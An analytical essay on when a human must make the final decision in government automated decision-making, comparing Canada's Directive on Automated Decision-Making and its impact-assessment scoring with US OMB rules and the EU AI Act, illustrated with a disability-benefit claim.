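# When a human must make the final decision: impact-graded rules in Canada and the US, and what they suggest for the EU AI Act

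## The points at which a human can enter an automated decision, and the three sets of rules

An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) traces the history of automation from mechanised production lines to systems that analyse data and decide with minimal human involvement. Government departments use automated decision systems to triage applications, estimate the probability of fraud and recommend whether someone should get a benefit. Many of the resulting decisions are administrative, meaning that an authorised official makes them under legal powers and they affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. Canada, the United States and the European Union all have rules that call for human involvement in at least some of these decisions.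 The rules differ on when the person has to act and how much that depends on what is at stake.

### One application, four moments

In a hypothetical case, a woman who can no longer work applies to a government department for a disability benefit. Software reads her form and medical reports, scores the claim and recommends refusal.

A person can first intervene before the woman applies, when the department decides whether to use the software. In Canada the department first completes a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which gives the system one of four impact levels. From the second level upward, qualified experts must also review the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for this, starting early enough to fix what the experts find but late enough that they can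 examine something close to the finished system. The documents they should receive include a description of the points at which humans intervene. Approval at this stage affects every future applicant at once. A reviewer can therefore catch problems that affect many people, such as training data that contain hardly anyone with the woman's illness, but not errors in a single application, such as her doctor ticking the wrong box.

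A human can next enter the process while the applicant's own file is open. In a final human decision, an officer decides the claim personally, and no outcome takes effect until then. An officer can also act at an earlier intervention point, a defined step before the outcome at which a person must do something with the case, such as checking that the software has read the medical reports correctly. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes systems that decide alone, systems that decide and have an officer review the result, systems that settle an intermediate question and leave the rest to an officer, and systems that only supply a score or a summary. The second arrangement is ambiguous because the officer may review the result before the decision letter goes out or only after the applicant has received her refusal.

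People can also act on the system while it runs. An officer who disagrees with a recommendation can override it, and a manager who sees refusals climbing for one group of claimants can have the software corrected or switched off. Managers need records to notice such patterns. Hundreds of overrides on the same ground, for example, show a fault in the system that overriding one decision at a time doesn't fix. In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed that Canadian departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to find and correct faults.

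The last point at which a human can enter is after-the-fact review, in which a person reconsiders the case once the decision has taken effect, usually because the applicant asks. This safeguard depends on the applicant, who has to understand the refusal, suspect that it is wrong, and have the time and health to contest it. The same 2024 proposals would have departments make the ways of challenging a decision "timely, effective, and easy to access", which suggests that having an appeal route was not considered enough.

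### Why the moment matters

Suppose the refusal was a mistake. The woman appeals, and two months later an officer reverses the decision and pays the arrears. If she had savings, she ends up roughly where she would have been. If she had none, she may have lost her flat by then, and the arrears will not get it back. Review after the fact is a good safeguard to the extent that reversing the decision ends the harm and the department can make up for the harm already done. Where neither is true, a person has to act before the decision takes effect.

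The four Canadian impact levels follow this reasoning quite closely. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes how long the effects at each level usually last and whether they are reversible, and its rule on human involvement changes between the second and third levels.

| Impact level | Expected impact | Usual course of the effects | Can the system decide without direct human involvement? |
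|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | Yes |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | No, a human makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | No, a human makes the final decision |

There are good reasons to leave the lower levels to later human review. If an officer has to decide every claim, all applicants must wait, including the many whom the software would have approved correctly within minutes. The delay harms those who are short of money. Reviewing only contested cases lets a department use its officers' time where someone has alleged an error.

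That case assumes, though, that people who are wrongly refused will complain and that their complaints will be reviewed quickly. An applicant who accepts a mistaken refusal never gets it corrected, so an error that could have been reversed becomes permanent. A slow review can turn a short-term harm into a long-term one. Neither assumption has much to do with the software, and a department could get both wrong even if its system is accurate.

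Having a human act earlier has its own weakness, because an officer who decides before the letter goes out can protect the applicant only by noticing the mistake, and people tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias). The reversibility argument therefore establishes when a human must act to be able to protect the applicant, but not whether acting then will protect them.

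The Canadian grading also depends on more than reversibility. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* bases a system's level on a total score, which counts duration and reversibility alongside the system's effects on rights, health and economic interests, the context in which it operates and the data it uses. A decision with irreversible effects can therefore still fall in the lower half of the scale if the system scores low on most other factors.

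### Three instruments

The Canadian directive is binding internal policy. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees federal administration, issued it under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act. According to the 2021 edition of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply. It applies to systems that a department developed or bought after that second date, and to older systems that have since been significantly modified. According to the Secretariat's scope guide, it binds approximately 97 institutions. Some large institutions are not covered, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which is excluded by its own statute. National security systems are also excluded, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can when using them.

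Canada's directive was revised in 2023. New systems had until October 2023 to meet the amended requirements and existing ones until April 2024, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. A further review followed, with publication planned for late spring 2025, according to the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. At least part of that revision seems to be in force, because the AIA guidance of May 2026 cites a subsection 6.5.2 on reporting that was in the 2024 proposals but not in the 2023 text.

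A department that breaches the directive answers to other parts of the government. The Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate that the Financial Administration Act allows, and the directive refers to the *Framework for the Management of Compliance* (2010) for the consequences for institutions and individual officials. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. A department that cannot meet a requirement must apply to a government-wide review board for an exception and give reasons. These arrangements give the refused applicant no remedy beyond the appeals already available under the benefit scheme and the general law. The directive also does not apply to private companies. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that Canada's proposed general statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, did not proceed after the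 prorogation of Parliament in January 2025.

The American rules are executive instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies' spending and management. OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 in 2024. On 3 April 2025 its new director, Russell Vought (2025), rescinded it and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Such rules can change quickly. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance, but a new director could rewrite the contents within about a year. M-25-21 binds all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulatory agencies, and covers both the AI they already use and AI they acquire later. It exempts AI that forms part of a national security system.

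The main sanction in M-25-21 is discontinuing the AI system. Agencies must apply a set of minimum practices to high-impact AI, the memorandum's category for AI whose use could have significant effects. If such a system does not perform at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies, and if the agency cannot properly mitigate the risk, it must stop using the system. This could hurt a benefits agency with a backlog of claims more than a reprimand would. But the agency itself judges whether its system performs well enough. The memorandum also governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public, so the woman in the example could not rely on it to demand that a person look at her claim.

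The EU AI Act is legislation, and it reaches much further. *The AI Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, lists technology companies, financial firms, healthcare, insurance and recruitment-technology providers, and public authorities among those the amended rules will cover. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Its aims, as restated in the amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), include a well-functioning internal market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that breaks the rules faces penalties under Article 99, while each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

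The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most stand-alone systems in August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted amendments that postponed them, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Canadian departments have worked under a rule on human decisions for more than six years, while European authorities have about a year before theirs applies.

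The instruments also differ in how they connect stakes to timing. Canada has four impact levels, and a human must make the final decision at Level III and above. The United States has a single threshold, above which agencies largely decide for themselves when a person intervenes. The EU has a single high-risk class, within which Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A fixed rule lets a department know before the first application arrives whether an officer will have to decide it. But the rule depends entirely on the classification, so a small error in the score can remove the human from thousands of cases. Discretion avoids this problem, but it leaves applicants, and anyone checking on their behalf, with a much less definite rule to cite.

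### Procedural fairness, the source of the Canadian grading

The idea that protection should rise with the stakes was already part of Canadian administrative law, the law on how public bodies use their powers, through the doctrine of procedural fairness. Broadly, the doctrine entitles people to know that an official is about to decide something about them, to put their side and, in many cases, to receive reasons. By the directive's definition, the law requires more procedural fairness the more a decision matters and the more it affects someone's rights and interests. Someone facing removal from the country can therefore expect a good deal more than the form and short reply that someone renewing a minor permit can expect.

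The directive's preamble commits the government to using AI in ways compatible with the principles of administrative law, including procedural fairness. The requirements for each level, including whether a human must make the final decision, divide the sliding scale into steps. At Level I, a department need not give notice that a system is involved. At Level II, it must post a plain-language notice, and from Level III it must also publish an account of how the system works and how it supports the decision. Staff training requirements rise from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, with a check that staff have taken them. The deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve a system's operation at Level III, and the Treasury Board must do so at Level IV.

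The directive's requirement to explain decisions applies "in addition to any applicable legal requirement", so a department with a Level I system must still treat its clients as fairly as the general law requires.

Translating the law into policy loses some sensitivity to individual cases, because the directive grades a system only once, for all the cases it will handle, and the stakes can vary a great deal between them. Two people who apply for the same disability benefit get the same level of protection under the directive, even if one has savings and the other is a month from eviction. Any allowance for that difference has to come from the officer, if there is one, or from the general law.

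## Working out whether Canada's directive applies and at what impact level

Before a department grades a system, it must establish that the directive covers that system. To be covered, a system must meet all five conditions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide.

### The scope test

The directive applies only if the organisation using the system is a department under the Financial Administration Act, which means it is listed in Schedule I, I.1 or II. The Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada Hub fall outside the directive because of their founding statutes. The Canadian Armed Forces do not meet the definition but National Defence does, so coverage of a personnel system could depend on which of the two uses it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive also exempts the Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.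 The Secretariat's 2024 proposals would have deleted that exemption, so those offices need to check the current text. The Secretariat puts the number of covered institutions at about 97. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting an American AI risk standard to Canada, gives about 400, but the Secretariat's figure is more reliable because it follows from the Act's schedules.

The directive does not apply to a system that predates 1 April 2020 unless the department has since changed its scope or functions in a way that could affect the decision. The Secretariat's examples of such changes are better analytical capabilities, a new group of clients, and use for another service, including when one department hands its software to another. Maintenance, security patches and a move to cloud hosting do not count. Retraining a model counts only if it significantly affects the system's analytical capabilities.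 This example is the hardest to apply, because a department that retrains its benefit software on three more years of claims may have software that works the same way but refuses different people.

Systems already in scope that departments developed or bought before 24 June 2025 were given until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive's latest revision, according to the Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a consultancy. *SCITUS* gives the same deadline.

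The system must also play a part in an administrative decision. This can include approving or refusing an application, assessing its supporting documents, appointing a public servant, authorising a drug for sale or opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The person affected may be a federal employee or a foreigner living abroad. The directive does not cover research, programme evaluation or drafting, because they do not directly affect anyone's rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat advises departments to consult their lawyers in doubtful cases.

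Next, the system must assist or replace human judgment. It need not use AI. Hand-written rules are enough if the people who wrote them drew on their own experience and discretion. The directive does not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as rejecting applicants under 18 where the regulations set that age, or software that calculates a cost from a published formula. It covers sorting applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, but not sorting them by age and province of residence.

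The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and even when the software only summarises the client's file for that officer. The department in the disability example could not avoid the directive by having an officer sign every refusal. This seems right, because the directive determines how much a human has to do, and it could not do that if a department could avoid it by adding a human who did very little. An officer who works from a summary may also never learn of a specialist's letter that the summary omits.

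Finally, the system must be in production, meaning it is in use and affects real clients. A pilot qualifies if its outputs contribute to decisions about even a few clients. Tests on sample data do not qualify, and neither do sandbox experiments whose results nobody applies to real cases. The department still has to plan for compliance while it builds the system, because several requirements must be met before launch. The directive excludes national security systems even if they meet all five conditions.

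### The questionnaire

A department with a covered system completes the AIA, preferably with a team that knows the service, its clients, the data and the design. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's version of 28 May 2026 has 106 questions. Of these, 65 measure risk and produce the raw impact score, which has a maximum of 169 points. The other 41 measure what the department has done about the risks and produce the mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77 points.

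| Risk area | Main subjects | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | Explainability, learning during use, protected characteristics | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | Kind of decision and line of business | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
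| Impact | Rights, health, economic interests, reversibility, duration | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, quality | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The questions about data can contribute slightly more to the impact level than the questions about what happens to people. There is a case for giving data so much weight, because poor or sensitive data make mistakes and privacy breaches more likely, and a department can estimate these risks before it decides any cases. But this weighting means the impact level only partly measures impact.

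The score becomes a percentage of 169, and the percentage gives the level.

| Impact level | Published band | Whole-number scores inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | 0 to 42 |
| II | 26% to 50% | 44 to 84 |
| III | 51% to 75% | 87 to 126 |
| IV | 76% to 100% | 129 to 169 |

These figures apply only to the 2026 questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the Secretariat's team revised the criteria and scoring over time. Older results therefore need to be read against the scale used at the time. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment-insurance system show Level II at 27 points, a total well within Level I today.

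### How mitigation can move a system across the line

The band does not always apply to the raw score. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, which is 61.6 points, the raw score stands. At 61.6 or above, the department deducts 15% from it. With R for the raw score and M for the mitigation score:

- if M < 61.6, the current score is R;
- if M ≥ 61.6, the current score is 0.85 × R;
- the percentage is the current score ÷ 169 × 100.

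Suppose the disability software has a raw score of 95. Without the deduction, 95 ÷ 169 is 56.2%, so the system is at Level III and a human must make the final decision on every claim. With the 15% deduction, the score is 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 47.8%, which puts the system at Level II. The software may then decide alone, even though the applicants, the data and the consequences of a mistaken refusal are the same.

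The deduction can have the same effect on any raw score from 85 to 99, taking it below the level at which a human must make the final decision. Half of 169 is 84.5, so a whole-number raw score must reach 85 to exceed 50%. The deduction brings a score back to 84.5 or below only if the raw score is at most 84.5 ÷ 0.85, or about 99.4.

| Raw score | Percentage without deduction | Score after deduction | Percentage after deduction | Effect |
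|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 49.7% | 71.4 | 42.2% | Level II either way |
| 87 | 51.5% | 73.95 | 43.8% | Level III becomes Level II |
| 95 | 56.2% | 80.75 | 47.8% | Level III becomes Level II |
| 99 | 58.6% | 84.15 | 49.8% | Level III becomes Level II |
| 102 | 60.4% | 86.7 | 51.3% | Level III either way |

The edges of that range depend on rounding. The published bands jump from 50% to 51%, and raw scores of 85 (50.3%) and 86 (50.9%) fall in the gap. If every score above 50% counts as Level III, the range is 85 to 99. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage shifts it to 86 to 100, and rounding down shifts it to 87 to 101. The 95-point example falls within all three ranges. The Government of Canada's README for the tool's open-source code explains how answers are weighted but not how the percentage is converted to a level. A department with a score in the gap should ask the Secretariat which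 level applies rather than choose a rounding rule itself.

The deduction can also lower a system from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is about 127 to 149, and from Level II to Level I if its raw score is about 43 to 49. A system that drops to Level I no longer needs peer review.

Rewarding mitigation is sensible in principle, since a department that has cleaned its data and tested for bias has made errors less likely. The tool's all-or-nothing threshold is harder to defend. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no credit, while one with 62 gets the full 15%. If the raw score is 95, a single answer, such as one about audit trails, could determine whether an officer reviews thousands of claims before they take effect.

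The measures that earn the points also don't have to replace what the officer would have done. Many concern privacy, data quality, record-keeping and the recourse process. A good audit trail helps to show afterwards why the software refused someone, but it does not prevent the refusal. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still qualify for the deduction by earning 62 of the other 67.

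The Secretariat also states that carrying out the measures the directive requires at a given level does not change the level. Only a new AIA with updated information can do so. A department rated at Level III early in the design can therefore add safeguards, answer the questionnaire again and come out at Level II. The new rating may be legitimate and the safeguards good, but the department still has an incentive to choose whichever measures score points, even though a final human decision might protect applicants better.

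### Where the score can go wrong

Departments answer the questions about their own systems. They know these systems best, but they also benefit from a lower impact level, especially when they are automating because they have too few officers for the backlog. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. Many answers require judgment, such as how long a refusal will affect a claimant, and a team under pressure can settle each doubtful one in its own favour without lying.

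Users can also easily try out different answers. According to the online page for version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, their answers stay on their own computers and they may use the tool as often as they need. A team could use this to compare two designs or, just as easily, to look for answers that avoid Level III, though this is not evidence that departments do the latter.

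The instruction for unknown answers is more troubling. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on the risk questions, ignorance can lower the impact level. Suppose a full set of answers would give the disability software 95 points, but the team cannot answer four questions on which the true answer is worth three points each. The score falls to 83, which is 49.1%, or Level II, even without any mitigation. A team that knows little about its training data, perhaps because a vendor supplied the model, could benefit most.

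The rule may be practical, since a department cannot know everything at the start of the design phase, and choosing the highest option for each unknown answer would push many ordinary projects into Levels III and IV. But if the aim is to protect people from unassessed risks, the highest option should be the default, at least in the published version. A department could then lower its score by finding out the answer.

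A third weakness is that the score is a sum of all the points, so a system with irreversible effects can end up in the lower half of the scale. The Impact area has 20 questions worth up to 52 points, so each question is worth at most 2.6 points on average, or about 1.5% of the total. A system with every available point for impact, kind of decision and project risk would get only 82 points from those areas, which is 48.5% and so Level II. In practice it would pick up points elsewhere, since it would almost certainly handle personal information, and five more would put it in Level III. On paper, a system could also reach Level III with no recorded effect on anyone, because full marks for data, system and algorithm come to 87 points.

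The requirements follow from the AIA result, and no single answer in the scoring method sets a minimum level. An irreversible decision can therefore score below Level IV, even though the directive's description of that level could lead a reader to expect it there. In its 2024 proposals, the Secretariat rewrote the descriptions so that each level also refers to the context and the data. This brings them closer to how the score is calculated, but gives no added protection to a person facing an irreversible mistake.

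A simple fix would be to set a minimum level. For example, the directive could require departments to treat a system as at least Level III whenever a wrong decision could cause serious, irreversible harm, whatever its total score. But almost any benefit refusal could cause such harm to someone, so the rule would need its own threshold, and departments would argue about that instead. I would still expect fewer bad results, because they would be arguing about harm rather than points for data formats.

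### The checks on self-scoring

The Secretariat asks departments to complete the AIA a second time, shortly before the system goes into production, to confirm that the results match the system they built. This should remove many of the unknown answers, because by then the team has chosen its data and tested the model. Afterwards, the department has to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, and for those with many clients. A system mistakenly rated Level II early on therefore misses the extra reviews suggested for its true level.

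Departments must publish the final AIA on the Open GovernmentPortal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had listed the timing of this release among the directive's challenges and risks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the 2023 amendments required departments to publish both the AIA and the peer review findings before launch. The Government of Canada's published results for a machine-learning tool that prioritises employment-insurance work show the points for individual answers, so a journalist or an advocacy group can see where a score came from and can spot a doubtful answer. They cannot easily check whether the answers are true, because the department keeps the supporting evidence.

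Peer reviewers can look at that evidence. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide of 6 January 2025, they begin by comparing the AIA answers with the available documents to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Their final report should include a statement validating the level. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* includes a question on whether any discrepancies would indicate a different level.

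Peer review applies at both Level II and Level III, so a system scored just below the threshold for a final human decision still gets a reviewer. This is the best answer to the worry about departments scoring their own systems. But a system wrongly placed at Level I gets no peer review, so nobody outside the project has to check the answers that put it there.

The value of the review depends on who does it. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. One expert is enough at Levels II and III, while Level IV requires at least two experts and two independent reports. Reviewers need about five years of relevant experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the Secretariat's guide counts payment for the review as a possible conflict. The guide also recommends choosing people from outside the department and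 warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. These precautions are sensible, but a consultant who hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften criticism.

The department can also reject the reviewers' recommendations if it gives its reasons. It does not have to publish that response, although the Secretariat encourages it to. It may also publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review. Under the 2023 text, a department could skip the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, whose referees would have no particular reason to check an AIA score. The 2024 proposals removed that option and added the AIA to the material that experts must review.

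### Would two teams reach the same level?

A scoring system with sharp boundaries needs assessors who answer consistently. Near the line between Levels II and III, a difference of two or three points in how assessors score the same software can determine whether a human has to decide each case.

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, come closest to a test. They put 38 students from a university course on AI and society in teams of three or four and gave each student a role, such as product manager or user representative. In one 80-minute session, each team completed version 0.10.0 of the Canadian AIA, a form from the US CIO Council or one from Microsoft for an imagined video chatbot. Some teams assessed a general-purpose chatbot, and others assessed one that conducted first-round job interviews.

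The students answered questionnaires before and after. Half changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product, and their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a scale where 5 meant very concerned. Students who had used the same form also tended to raise similar new worries. For example, some of those who had completed the Canadian form wrote about audit trails. The choice of questions therefore appears to shape which risks people notice, which matters for a tool that gives more points to data than to impact.

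But Johnson and Heidari measured the students' opinions, not whether teams assessing the same system got the same score. They ran no significance tests, and they warn that students in a role-play lack the knowledge of people who run a real service. Their results therefore cannot show how reliable the Canadian levels are. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has issued a separate AIA guide partly to make departments' answers more consistent, so it evidently thinks consistency needs work. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by giving ten teams in different departments the documents for the same system, one that scores around 90, and counting how many conclude that a human must make the final decision.

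## What each Canadian impact level requires of the human decision-maker

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive lets systems at Levels I and II decide "without direct human involvement". At Levels III and IV, it requires humans to intervene at specific points and to make the final decision. The Secretariat has since updated the directive, but the 2023 wording is still the best place to start because the later changes build on it.

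### The two duties at Levels III and IV

Intervention points and the final human decision are separate duties, and a department could meet one without the other. Suppose the disability software extracts a diagnosis from the medical reports, then scores the claimant's capacity to work, then drafts a decision. An officer who comes in only at the end has to rely on the earlier stages. If the software misread a specialist's letter, the mistake has already affected the score and the draft, and the officer has little reason to open the letter. An intervention point after the first stage, where someone compares the extracted facts with the reports, could catch the mistake before it affects the score or the draft.

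A department could also have good intervention points and still leave the decision to the software. For example, a clerk could confirm the diagnosis and the dates, and the software could then refuse the claim. The facts would be right, but no person would have judged whether they justify a refusal, which is hard to judge if the illness comes and goes. Requiring a final human decision means that an officer with the legal power to decide the claim must make that judgment.

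The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide includes an arrangement in which the system makes the final decision and an officer then reviews it. This arrangement does not fit Level III. A department that has officers check refusals after the software has issued them therefore does not meet the rule, however careful the checks are.

The rule also covers approvals. Some departments automate only favourable outcomes, on the reasonable view that applicants won't object to a quick approval. One example of federal AI in Macdonald's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (2025) is the immigration department's use of AI to triage applications and make positive eligibility determinations. Software may determine eligibility even at Level III if that is only one step towards the final decision, but if it is the final decision, a human has to make it, even in the easiest cases.

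Intervention points may become more important as the software does more by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the directive's definition of an automated decision system may cover an AI agent that delegates tasks or carries out transactions. Such an agent might write to a claimant's employer before an officer decides the claim, and the officer could not undo that by rejecting the agent's recommendation.

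Below Level III, the 2023 text requires very little human involvement while a case is open. Subsection 6.3.11 requires a system to allow for human intervention "when appropriate", but the appendix that sets out the details prescribes none for Levels I and II, so the officer who hears an appeal may be the first person to look at a Level II claim. Departments must still monitor outcomes on a schedule and give clients any available recourse options.

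### What the fourth review proposed

The first three reviews of the directive seem to have left the human-decision rule unchanged. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) summarises what each of those reviews did, and the Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) lists seven changes from the third, such as extending the directive to hiring and other internal services. Neither the summary nor the list includes a change to the rule.

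The fourth review began in summer 2024. That November the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat circulated draft wording, and it ran a survey on the proposals until 8 January 2025.

| | 2023 text | November 2024 draft (a proposal, not law) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement | The same, but people take part in quality assurance and can override the system's decisions |
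| Levels III and IV | Specific intervention points and a final human decision | Clearly defined human involvement and a final human decision; people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and can override it |
| All levels | Scheduled monitoring of outcomes | Departments also record complaints, unexpected impacts and overrides, and use the records to correct faults |

The Secretariat described the change at the lower levels as a clarification that people are still involved in quality assurance and overrides when the system makes the decision. The change would have helped the claimant only modestly, because a power to override helps her only if someone looks at her case, and the draft did not require anyone to. The consultation slides mention notifying people when the system produces undesirable outputs, but the draft text does not. A duty to notify would at least have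 directed staff to particular files, although software can flag only the problems it can detect.

At the higher levels, the draft would have done more by having an officer review recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. To review a recommendation for accuracy, the officer has to check it against the facts. Reviewing it for appropriateness seems to require a further judgment about whether the outcome suits this claimant, so an officer could reject a recommendation that contained no factual error. The 2023 text had no comparable description of the officer's task.

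The same draft replaced "specific human intervention points" with "clearly defined human involvement", and the slides don't explain why. The change may only have been one of vocabulary, since the draft replaced "intervention" with "involvement" elsewhere too. But an auditor can find an intervention point in a process diagram and check the logs to see whether anyone acted there. Involvement could be spread through the process, which would make it harder to verify.

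The duty to record overrides came from the part of the review about people with disabilities, where the Secretariat wanted departments to document system failures and correct them. This makes sense because claimants with rare conditions are likely to be poorly represented in the data. Officers may have to correct the software's treatment of them repeatedly, and without records each officer would have to solve the same problem alone.

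A count of overrides can mislead, though. Twelve overrides in a year could mean that the software is very accurate or that officers agree with whatever it recommends. To find out which, a manager would at least need to know how many cases the officers decided and re-examine some of those in which they agreed with the software. The draft would have helped a little, because it required departments to document the system's assessments as well as its decisions. A department could then compare the software's recommendations with the officers' decisions, but the draft did not require it to publish the comparison.

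Departments would also have had to send the Secretariat a summary, approved by the responsible assistant deputy minister, of how their use of the system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive's requirements. The summary was due before the system went into production, so it could describe the role planned for officers but not how they behave once they have a backlog.

### The directive in force since June 2025

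The review ended with an updated directive in June 2025, according to Macdonald, who directs the Secretariat's Responsible Data and AI team. Older systems reportedly had until 24 June 2026 to comply, so every system the directive covers should now meet the updated text unless the department has an exception. Some commentary still cites the directive as amended in April 2023, including *Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026.

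The main threshold for human involvement still appears to be Level III. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's AIA guidance of October 2025 lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the impact level. According to The Button Newsletter's coverage of the 2026 deadline, direct human intervention becomes mandatory at Level III.

Two of the draft's administrative proposals also seem to have been adopted. The October 2025 guidance requires departments to approve their AIAs when they review them, as the draft proposed, and the new subsection 6.5.2 on reporting appeared in the draft as the compliance summary.

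The evidence on override records is weaker. In the 2023 text, subsection 6.3.6 required a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's assessment of how a project affects different groups of people. The October 2025 guidance cites the same requirement as 6.3.8, so the update probably added two duties ahead of it. The draft had added one, the duty to record overrides. The numbering is consistent with that duty having become law, but it does not prove this or show whether the new wording on quality assurance, or on accuracy and appropriateness, survived. Departments should treat any of these as requirements only if they appear in the current directive.

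It is also unclear who must approve a Level II system. The Button Newsletter reports that deputy ministers must personally authorise systems at Levels II and III. The 2023 text required no approval at Level II, and the draft required approval from an assistant deputy minister. Either the final text requires more senior approval than the draft did, or the newsletter is mistaken. A department with a Level II system needs to find out which before launch.

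### Explanation, training and approval

Officers need some understanding of the software to decide well, and claimants need to know something about the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it. The directive therefore increases other requirements along with human involvement. The table uses the 2023 text to compare the lowest impact level with the two levels at which a human must make the final decision.

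| Requirement | Level I | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A general explanation of common results, published online | An individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | The same as Level III |
| Training | None | Documentation on the system's design and functions, and completed courses | The same documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
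| Approval to operate | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Level II staff needed only the documentation. Documentation alone is a weak basis for overseeing software that decides claims by itself, since someone has to notice when its results look wrong.

The 2024 draft would have required role-specific training at all four levels for every employee who develops, uses or manages such a system, or makes decisions relating to it. At Levels III and IV, the training would have been recurring and covered the technical side of the system. The draft dropped the separate requirement to verify completion at Level IV, so the training requirements at the top two levels would have been practically identical.

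It also proposed a useful addition to the explanation, which would have told refused claimants how officers used the system's output as well as the main factors behind it. Officers who know that the letter must describe how they used the output have a reason to consider it carefully. Departments could still defeat the purpose with a standard sentence saying that an officer considered the recommendation together with all the evidence, since a claimant can't easily check this.

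### The jump between Levels II and III

The human's role changes abruptly at Level III. If a department handles 40,000 claims a year and an officer spends 15 minutes on each, a Level III system would require 10,000 officer hours, or about seven full-time staff working 1,500 hours a year each. With a Level II system, the department would need nobody to decide claims, even though the two systems' scores may differ by only a few points.

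Some abruptness is unavoidable, because a person either decides a particular claim or doesn't. But a directive could more gradually change which claims need a human decision. At Level II, for instance, it could let software approve claims and require an officer to decide the refusals. Officers would then spend their time on the decisions where a mistake hurts the claimant most, although a wrongly approved claimant may later have to repay the money.

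Officers could instead decide a random 5% of Level II claims before the outcome takes effect. In the example, this would take 500 hours, a third of one officer's year. It would directly protect only the claimants in the sample, but the department would learn how often its software is wrong, and other claimants would benefit when it fixed the faults. The draft's reference to quality assurance could have led to something similar, but it did not set an amount, so a department could have read it as requiring only one meeting a year.

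The fourth review also proposed banning some uses of AI regardless of the system's impact score. These included inferring emotions to make a decision without human oversight, and taking policing action based solely on an AI-predicted crime score. The Secretariat proposed putting the bans in a different instrument, the Directive on Service and Digital, and asked for views on this approach. Such bans would protect people even when a system scored too low to require a final human decision, but they would cover only the listed uses, and the examples did not include an ordinary benefit refusal.

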